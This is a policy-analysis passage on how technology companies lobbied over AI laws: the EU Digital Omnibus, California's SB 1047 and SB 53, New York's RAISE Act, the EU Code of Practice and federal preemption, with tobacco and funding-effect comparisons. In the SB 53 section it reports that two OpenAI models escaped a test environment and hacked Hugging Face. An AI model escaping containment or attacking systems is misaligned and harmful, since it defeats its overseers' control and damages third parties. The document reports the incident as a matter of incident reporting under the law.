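Researchers have long disagreed about how much comments matter. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence on agency rules. Susan Webb Yackee and others later used more data and found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have more influence than other groups. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

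Even a direct reply from an agency can be misleading. Alexander Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide the policy.

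A researcher therefore can't count how often an agency mentions Google and treat the total as a measure of Google's influence. The remaining third doesn't prove influence either, since several groups may have asked for the same change or the agency may already have planned it. Comparing the legal text before and after the comments is better than counting mentions, but it doesn't show why the text changed.

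### Matching industry demands to the Digital Omnibus

The best-known comparison of this kind for AI concerns the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and described it as simplification. One bill amended the AI Act and another data protection law. The most prominent change was a delay to the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses job applicants, exams or loan applications.

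Two months later, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). They compared the Commission's wording for eight of the proposed changes, three to the AI Act and five to data protection law, with statements from technology companies and their trade associations. The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group, counted seven of the eight as close matches. The exception is presumably a change to the rules on automated decisions, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute mainly to insurers.

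Some of the Commission's proposals closely match what companies asked for. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest US technology companies, wanted the law to clarify that data under a code or pseudonym is not personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify anyone from it. The Commission proposed much the same. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, wanted permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when checking any AI system for bias. The AI Act allowed this only for high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed extending it to other systems.

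Other matches are looser. Google asked the German government to support letting companies refuse a person's request for their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed letting companies refuse when the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Both changes would help companies turn down requests, but not the same ones. A company with badly organised records could use Google's version, while the Commission's would mainly affect people who want their data for another reason, such as a dispute with an employer.

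The way the campaigners chose their examples is a bigger weakness. They started with changes they considered harmful and looked for companies that had asked for them. They did not count the industry requests that the Commission turned down, although they quote some of them. Meta wanted a pause in applying and enforcing the AI Act, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the compulsory registration of AI systems. The Commission proposed neither. Seven matches would suggest that companies got most of what they wanted if they had made ten requests, but very little of it if they had made 200.

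### What the EU adopted

Parliament and the member states then amended the AI bill. Parliament approved the result on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. The member states agreed on 29 June, and the law took effect in late July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The three AI Act changes on the campaigners' list fared differently:

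| Subject | What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | No registration | No registration | Registration stays, with less information required |
| Start of the high-risk rules | At least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | A date tied to the standards, with a final deadline | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
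| Sensitive data for finding bias | Permission for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Wider permission | Wider permission, only "where strictly necessary" |

Industry lost on registration. Under the AI Act, a company can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field, such as recruitment, poses no significant risk and so is exempt from the high-risk rules. The public register matters because it lets outsiders see which companies have made that decision. The Commission's draft gave industry what it wanted on registration, but this was reversed about seven months later, so comparing industry's requests with the draft alone would have missed the loss.

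The trade associations wanted the rules' start dates tied to the standards, so that every further delay to the standards would postpone the rules. Parliament and the member states both rejected this plan, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies got a delay with fixed dates instead. The rules on listed uses will start 16 months later than originally planned, but any standard that comes out after 2 December 2026 will leave companies less than 12 months to prepare for them.

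Companies got most of what they wanted on sensitive data. One argument that this change serves the public is that it is hard to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reply that attempts to correct bias this way often fail and give companies an excuse to collect more data. Their objection would be easier to assess if the law required companies to publish what they had fixed using the extra data.

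The law also makes changes that were not on the list, and only some of them favour business. It exempts most machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and gives providers already on the market four more months to label AI-generated content. But it also bans AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, and it gives the Commission's AI Office more authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

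The omnibus changed little for the safety of the most advanced models. The duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to fine their providers kept their original dates. The delay mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as recruitment and lending. These can include AI developers, but a bank that buys a credit-scoring system benefits just as directly.

### Late standards, member states and Washington

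The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late, and the dates support it. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Commission proposed the delay three months after the second missed deadline. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the requested standards.

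If late standards caused the delay, only the rules that depend on them should have been postponed, and that is roughly what happened. The high-risk rules were postponed, while the general-purpose duties, for which companies can use a voluntary code, kept their original dates. A Commission that was simply obeying the largest technology companies would have had more reason to postpone the duties on their models.

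Late standards can't explain the other two changes, however. A company doesn't need a technical standard to enter its system in a database, and the law's stated reason for allowing wider use of sensitive data is the need to find bias in more kinds of system. Industry may be partly responsible for the delay, since companies and consultancies hold more than half the seats on the committee that writes the standards. But nobody has shown that they slowed the committee's work, and national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

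In the law's preamble, the European Union does acknowledge outside influence on one change, which was not among the campaigners' eight. The AI Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The new law only requires them to take measures that support this understanding. The European Union attributes the change partly to "experience shared by stakeholders" and to the burden on smaller businesses. This is the nearest equivalent to the South African Treasury's responses, although the preamble doesn't name the stakeholders.

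An impact assessment might have given a fuller explanation, since the Commission normally uses one to compare options and explain its choice. It did not carry out a comprehensive one for the omnibus, according to a November 2026 item on *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org. Without one, outsiders have little evidence of which alternatives officials considered before they wrote the draft.

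Member states also asked for changes. The German government asked for limits on people's requests for their data, in a paper that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe as influential. Google had already written to the same government in August 2025 to ask for a similar limit. Germany may have wanted the change anyway, but it may also have passed Google's request on to Brussels, so its paper doesn't rule out industry influence.

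The five data protection changes are still undecided, so the companies' success on this part of the list can't be judged yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that member states agreed their position on that bill on 21 October 2026, and that it would open personal data to AI training. The registration rule shows how much a bill can change before it becomes law.

Pressure from the United States is the hardest cause to separate from lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe a year-long campaign by the Trump administration and the largest technology companies to delay the AI Act. The administration had its own reasons to object to European rules on American exports and might have done so without encouragement. But companies also ask Washington for this kind of help, as OpenAI did in 2025 over foreign copyright rules. The companies' submissions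 in Brussels don't show whether the Commission gave way to the companies, to the US government or to both.

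## Histories of individual laws: who asked for what, and what changed

Even when a law matches a company's request, the legislature might have written the same text without being asked. A history of the law can sometimes show whether the request made a difference. The researcher puts drafts, letters, meetings and votes in date order, lists the plausible causes of each change, and looks for the evidence each cause would have left. Political scientists call this method process tracing.

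Some evidence can only rule out an explanation. If legislators cut a clause before a company complained about it, the complaint did not cause the cut. Other evidence comes close to proof, such as a sponsor's admission that he dropped the clause to satisfy a particular opponent. Spending totals can't provide this kind of evidence, because nobody can tie them to particular clauses. But process tracing depends on written records, and legislators settle many amendments in private.

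### SB 1047 and Anthropic's list of changes

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill required outside audits and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill's successor.

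OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported it. Anthropic set conditions. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) promised its support if the legislature made every change on a long list. Wiener amended the bill three weeks later, and Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes the changes on behalf of a group that backed it. Here is what happened to six of Anthropic's requests, in that bill and in SB 53 a year later:

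| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main powers | No such regulator |
| No penalties before harm occurs, except for dishonesty, ignoring one's own plan or imminent danger | Mostly granted, though courts could still step in early | Penalties for dishonesty, missing reports or ignoring one's own plan |
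| Count the quality of the safety plan when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Granted | No liability provision |
| Drop identity checks on customers of cloud companies | Refused | No checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Duties on contractors eased | Contractors left out |

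Anthropic probably influenced the August amendments. It had requested specific changes before they were made. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Calvin credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, so others may have asked for some of the same changes.

Most of what Anthropic failed to get in 2024 was in SB 53 a year later. This is consistent with the company having lasting influence, but by then an expert group appointed by Newsom had also recommended a law built on transparency. SB 53 does not include shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

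The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition. Some opponents warned that the bill would burden start-ups, but Brookings points out that it placed duties only on developers of very large and costly models.

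Pressure also came from Democratic members of Congress, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" after the amendments. Newsom rejected one common argument against the bill, that California has no role in regulating risks to national security. Companies clearly tried to stop SB 1047, but the record doesn't show whether they caused the veto. Anthropic's opinion is the most useful on whether the public lost by the veto, because the company would have had to obey the law. It judged that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, though it was not certain.

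### What SB 53 lost in its last weeks

Wiener based SB 53 on the expert group's June 2025 report. The bill required developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let them decide what it contained. Wiener ruled out liability early on, ending one social media post about the bill with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

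Legislators then narrowed the bill in late August and early September. The description below of the summer draft comes mainly from the July edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). "Weights" are the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model and train away its safeguards.

| Provision | Summer 2025 draft | Final law |
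|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it only if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to property | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risk from models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
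| Casualties that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Barred |

The lower casualty figure made the law stricter. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from. The other changes weakened the bill, and the committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Like the South African Treasury's explanation of its sugar tax, this is an official statement of cause. It answers the second question for the opponents as a group, whose concerns led legislators to change the bill.

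It doesn't identify the opponents. Wiener's office told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the newspaper asked who had been involved in individual edits, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that two super PACs opposed to AI regulation had launched shortly before the bill lost its audits, but the timing alone doesn't show that anyone was worried about them.

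The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third trade association wrote to thank Wiener for recent improvements but still opposed the bill unless he changed more. They complained, among other things, that it selected developers by revenue. The amendments had just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so somebody else probably wanted that change.

In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept a federal standard, but only one at least as strict as its own. This is much less than OpenAI asked for, and the letter may have had no effect on the law.

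Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that the law would legally require practices that Anthropic and other large developers already followed. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected large companies to want this kind of requirement. The requirement could also stop those companies from abandoning the practices later.

The public had about a week to react to the final amended text, which appeared on 5 September. A transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that the committee heard the bill again on 11 September, with two witnesses on each side and two minutes for each. The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

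In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The hack fell outside California's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The summer draft, written before the cuts, might have covered the incident, because it made loss of control that damaged property reportable. Nobody has had to decide whether the hack caused property damage in the legal sense.

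Even then, the public lost little in this case. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, whereas a report under the draft would have gone to the attorney general, who would have published only an anonymous yearly summary. The cut would matter much more if a developer chose not to disclose an incident.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for such conduct during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company who thinks the added costs could protect OpenAI from newer competitors. That could happen if the duties applied to small companies, but most of SB 53's duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue.

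Audits have partly returned as well. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law on who may act as an independent AI verifier and another that sets up a register of auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. The laws regulate auditors but don't restore the yearly audit of frontier developers that SB 53 lost.

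### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its court fight with Musk, who was trying to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, who had written the summary of SB 1047's amendments and by then worked for Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. Calvin made this public in October and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators and others.

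Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's position, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups, and that subpoenas are routine in litigation. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. OpenAI is not on the committee's list of registered opponents, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it lobbied against the bill.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money, but less well for the demand for messages about a state bill that was not at issue in the lawsuit. Tobacco companies used litigation in a similar way. In the early 1990s, R.J. Reynolds subpoenaed the records of researchers who had shown that small children recognised its cartoon camel. OpenAI's subpoenas had no visible effect on the law, since Encode kept campaigning and SB 53 passed within weeks. They might have discouraged other groups from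 getting involved, but confirming that would require finding those groups and asking them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it in the new year. This is a common arrangement in New York, where governors use the threat of a veto to obtain changes. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the rewritten law:

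| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Theft of weights or loss of control | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
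| State body that receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

Hochul said New York should build on California's law, SB 53, so that the two states had a common standard. The text supports this explanation, since the two laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. According to press reports at the time, Hochul had first proposed replacing almost the whole bill with SB 53.

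California legislators had narrowed their text to satisfy opponents before New York copied it, so lobbying in Sacramento may have weakened New York's law without any further lobbying in Albany. Around the time Newsom signed SB 53, Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the San Francisco Public Press that New York's bill closed the gap in California's by defining a safety incident more widely, but within months New York had adopted much the same gap.

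Technology trade groups and the super PAC Leading the Future opposed the RAISE Act and clearly tried to influence it. Hochul negotiated the rewrite in private, and there is too little evidence to show whether she acted for those groups, for uniformity, or both. New York's legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and heavier fines than California's for repeat offences. OpenAI backed the rewritten law.

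It is hard to judge whether the public lost until the law takes effect, and outsiders may struggle to judge even then, because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. In October 2026, the law's sponsor, state senator Andrew Gounardes, and Assembly member Jordan Wright proposed a second act that would send state-licensed examiners into companies and let the state limit the computing power those companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

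### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission's AI Office, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers got their own workshops with the experts, while civil society groups mostly had to rely on large online meetings and written comments.

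Holding separate workshops made practical sense because the developers would have to carry out the measures and knew the most about their own testing. The workshops also let companies object without anyone there to answer them.

The clearest weakening was in the risks that developers must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested, and the final Code partly reversed this change. It names four risks that every developer of the most powerful models must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

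The requirement for outside evaluation remained. A developer must have independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. These exceptions could become large, depending on how the AI Office interprets them. Public disclosure is weaker, because developers need to publish summaries of their safety plans only if doing so helps reduce the risks.

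Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Its refusal is evidence against the idea that industry simply wrote the text. But the other signatures don't prove that the Code is strict, because signing gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI also offered its signature to California as a substitute for the state's own requirements.

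Companies plainly tried to shape the Code, and some of the changes suited them. The drafts are public, but most of the comments on them are not, so outsiders can't match edits to requests. In the spring of 2025 the US government was also pressing the Commission to drop the Code, which could explain any late softening. To show that the public lost out, someone would need to find a serious risk that the third draft or the final text let a developer ignore and that an earlier draft would have required it to address.

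### How tobacco companies used preemption

American towns began to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s, and tobacco companies had trouble stopping them. A company can send lobbyists to 50 state capitals but not to thousands of town councils, whose members regularly meet their voters. The industry therefore asked state legislatures for statewide laws, which typically required something modest, such as a non-smoking section, and barred towns from going further. Health groups often split over these bills because some wanted any statewide protection they could get.

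In a 1994 speech that later came out in litigation, the Philip Morris executive Tina Walls explained why the company wanted statewide laws. She said they would move the fight from communities to legislatures, where the company was stronger. The same year, Philip Morris sponsored a ballot measure in California that would have replaced strict local rules with a weaker state one. Voters rejected it by more than two to one.

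The tactic worked well elsewhere. At the end of 2004, 19 states still barred towns from restricting smoking in at least some workplaces or restaurants, and five years later the number had fallen to 12. The harm to the public is also fairly clear, because restaurant smoke harms the people who work there and the barred local rules would have removed it.

SB 53 contains a clause of this type, which stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The clause has probably had little effect so far, because few cities would try to regulate how a company trains an AI model. The larger conflict is between the states and the federal government.

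### The federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for this moratorium. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed it as too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, and an attempt to revive it in a defence bill failed later that year.

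In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states went on to pass more AI laws.

Later proposals have offered something in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would block state laws aimed at AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require large developers to address catastrophic risks and disclose them, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that followed in September.

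| Proposal | What states would lose | What the country would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | No federal safety rule |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | Duties on catastrophic risk and audits of the leading developers twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |

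House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

### The case for one national rule

The case for a national rule is stronger for AI models than for restaurants. A town can ban smoking in its restaurants without affecting those in the next town. But a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere. Unless the developer withdraws from the strictest state, that state's rule on training applies in practice to the whole country, even though people in the other 49 states have no vote on it.

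Overlapping rules also take up the time of people who could be working on safety. A developer might have to report the same accident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. Some tests need classified knowledge of weapons, which Lehane argues states don't have. Only the federal government can negotiate limits with China. A national law could also be stricter than the state laws it replaces. The June draft, for example, included the outside audits that California had dropped.

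These are good reasons for a federal safety law, and most would be good no matter who gave them. They are much weaker reasons to block state laws before a federal one exists, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Anthropic made this point to Newsom in 2024, writing that national security risks might in theory be best handled federally but that Congress would probably not act in time.

The patchwork of state laws is also smaller than OpenAI's count of 781 state bills makes it sound. That count covered every AI-related subject, and most bills never pass. On frontier safety, New York copied California's definitions. OpenAI now encourages this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws grow into a national standard while Congress debates.

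Several companies openly asked for preemption, but they have failed in Congress so far, and no federal statute has displaced a state safety law. The threat of preemption may still have made governors more cautious. Hochul signed her weakened bill about a week after Trump's order, but she had been negotiating it for months and nobody has shown a connection. Whether a future federal statute would leave the public worse off depends on how strict its duties are and whether they begin before the state laws lapse.

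## Studies of who pays for the research

During the debate over SB 1047, legislators disagreed about how much evidence there was that AI models could cause a catastrophe. AI developers produce much of that evidence, and technology companies have funded many of the academics who could check it. Health researchers faced the same problem with drug, food and tobacco companies, so they measured how often studies favoured the companies that funded them.

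### How companies influence science

Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 sources on how companies try to influence science and its use in policy. They found eight industries doing so: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, extraction (such as mining), food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, drugs and medical technology, and tobacco. They sorted what the companies did into five broad strategies:

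- **Influence how researchers carry out and publish studies.** A mining company in Papua New Guinea underestimated the harm from its mine by leaving some variables unmeasured.
- **Influence how people interpret studies.** A plastics trade body called a *Lancet* article on fetal deaths "worthless" and "naïve".
- **Spread favourable findings and keep others out of sight.** Coca-Cola set up an institute that briefed health professionals on nutrition under the institute's own name.
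- **Change the rules on how officials use science.** Tobacco companies lobbied for a higher standard of proof.
- **Build trust in industry's science.** Companies promote their links with respected experts but hide that they paid for a study.

Within these strategies, the model lists 19 narrower methods. Tobacco companies used all of them and gambling companies used ten, although Legg and colleagues warn that a method missing for an industry may only mean that they found no evidence of it. They included only sources about industry influence, and chose some of those to fill gaps in the model. The model therefore describes what companies have done but does not estimate how much company-funded research is misleading.

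### From a research centre to a standard of proof

In the 1980s, as evidence grew that secondhand smoke causes disease, Philip Morris and other tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) write in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* that the center's purpose was to mislead the public about passive smoking. Legal settlements forced the center to close in the late 1990s.

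The tobacco companies also tried to change what counts as proof. Epidemiologists often express a danger as a relative risk, the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. The companies adapted guidelines from a chemical industry association and argued that officials should reject any study that did not show a relative risk above two. The relative risk from second-hand smoke is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease.

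A relative risk as small as 1.3 can mean many deaths. If heart disease kills 100 in every 100,000 unexposed people each year, it would kill 130 in every 100,000 exposed people. Among ten million people who breathe other people's smoke, that is 3,000 extra deaths a year, which officials would have had to ignore under the companies' rule. Scientists do have reason to be careful with small relative risks, because an unmeasured difference between the groups can produce one. They usually check whether many studies of different designs agree, which a fixed threshold prevents.

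The tobacco industry promoted its criteria for judging research through public relations campaigns for "sound science" and "good epidemiology". In the 1990s it lobbied unsuccessfully to write them into the European Union's rules for assessing risk. It had more success in the United States with the Information Quality Act. Legg and colleagues call Philip Morris the driving force behind the Act, which makes federal agencies issue quality guidelines for the science they use and lets outsiders, including companies, challenge that science. Over the next five years, chemical, food and fossil fuel companies used the Act to attack minor points in individual studies, although officials had been weighing those studies together.

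The evidence in this case is clear that companies tried to change the rules, and fairly good that they succeeded. It is less certain that the public lost. Anyone can use a right to challenge bad data, and Legg and colleagues don't estimate how many health rules the challenges delayed. The harm is also uncertain for the EU reforms known as "Better Regulation", which British American Tobacco promoted because it expected them to make health rules harder to pass. Such reforms rely on impact assessments, and a full one would have helped outsiders understand the Digital Omnibus.

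### How large the funding effect is

The funding effect is the tendency of company-funded studies to favour the company in their conclusions more often than independent studies do. The best estimate comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

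| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding (hiding who got which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first row implies that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The usual checks for sloppy methods don't explain the gap, since sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them and better on blinding.

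Some of the gap is probably innocent, because companies mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed. But that can't explain the last row, since a good product gives a researcher no reason to write a conclusion that departs from the data. It also can't explain why trials that compare two companies' statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) tend to favour whichever company paid, since two rival drugs can't each be better than the other.

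More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials funded by both industry and other sources.

The effect can be much larger in food research. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reported favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. Favourable results were therefore about 17 times as likely with sweetener industry funding, but with so few reviews the true figure could be anywhere from two to 127. The sugar and water industries, which compete with diet drinks,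 funded the other four reviews, and all four came out against the sweeteners, although they covered much the same evidence as the reviews funded by the sweetener industry.

*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the research. None of the 16 experiments funded by industry alone reported an unfavourable outcome, while seven of the other 19 did.

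There is at least one exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal experiments and found that independent researchers reported larger benefits than companies did. Companies have good reason to want accurate results at this stage, because they will lose a lot of money if they take a useless drug into human trials. Even so, the written conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry funding and in 21 of 28 without it. The direction of the funding effect seems to depend on what the sponsor needs from a study, which matters when AI developers test their own models.

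### Sound studies of convenient questions

A study can be accurate and still mislead officials about the larger problem. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, even when the methods meet high standards, a sponsor's influence can affect how the question is framed, how researchers carry out the study, and whether they report all of it.

Drug trials provide a simple example of framing. If a company compares its new drug only with a placebo, the trial can't show whether an older and cheaper drug works just as well. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug as the comparison. The paper also describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which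 about 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if all of those studies are right, an official who reads them will learn far more about inactivity than about highly processed food.

Sometimes the funding agreement limits what researchers can study. Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and pledged it nearly $1 billion. Legg and colleagues found that the agreement tied the money to research on "tobacco harm reduction", which mostly means moving smokers to e-cigarettes and similar products, rather than to research on wider measures. The first version of the agreement described the foundation as free from the company's influence, but the 2020 version changed this to free from "improper influence".

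A sponsor can also influence research without asking researchers for anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest work already tends to suit it. In a field of 100 researchers, half might use a method that often detects harm and half a method that rarely does. If a company funds only the second half, and the money lets them publish twice as much, two-thirds of the papers will come from the method that rarely detects harm, even though nobody has changed their mind or falsified anything. The funded researchers may also get promoted sooner and train more students.

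Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that research involving Meta applied a more lenient statistical standard to a possible benefit of Facebook than to a possible harm. Meta researchers accepted a fairly lenient threshold (p < 0.1) when measuring whether Facebook improved well-being. In a joint project with academics on the 2020 US election, one result suggested that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The raw p-value was 0.015, which would easily have met the lenient threshold, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the team treated the result as not significant. The correction is good practice, since testing many outcomes will produce a few significant results by chance.

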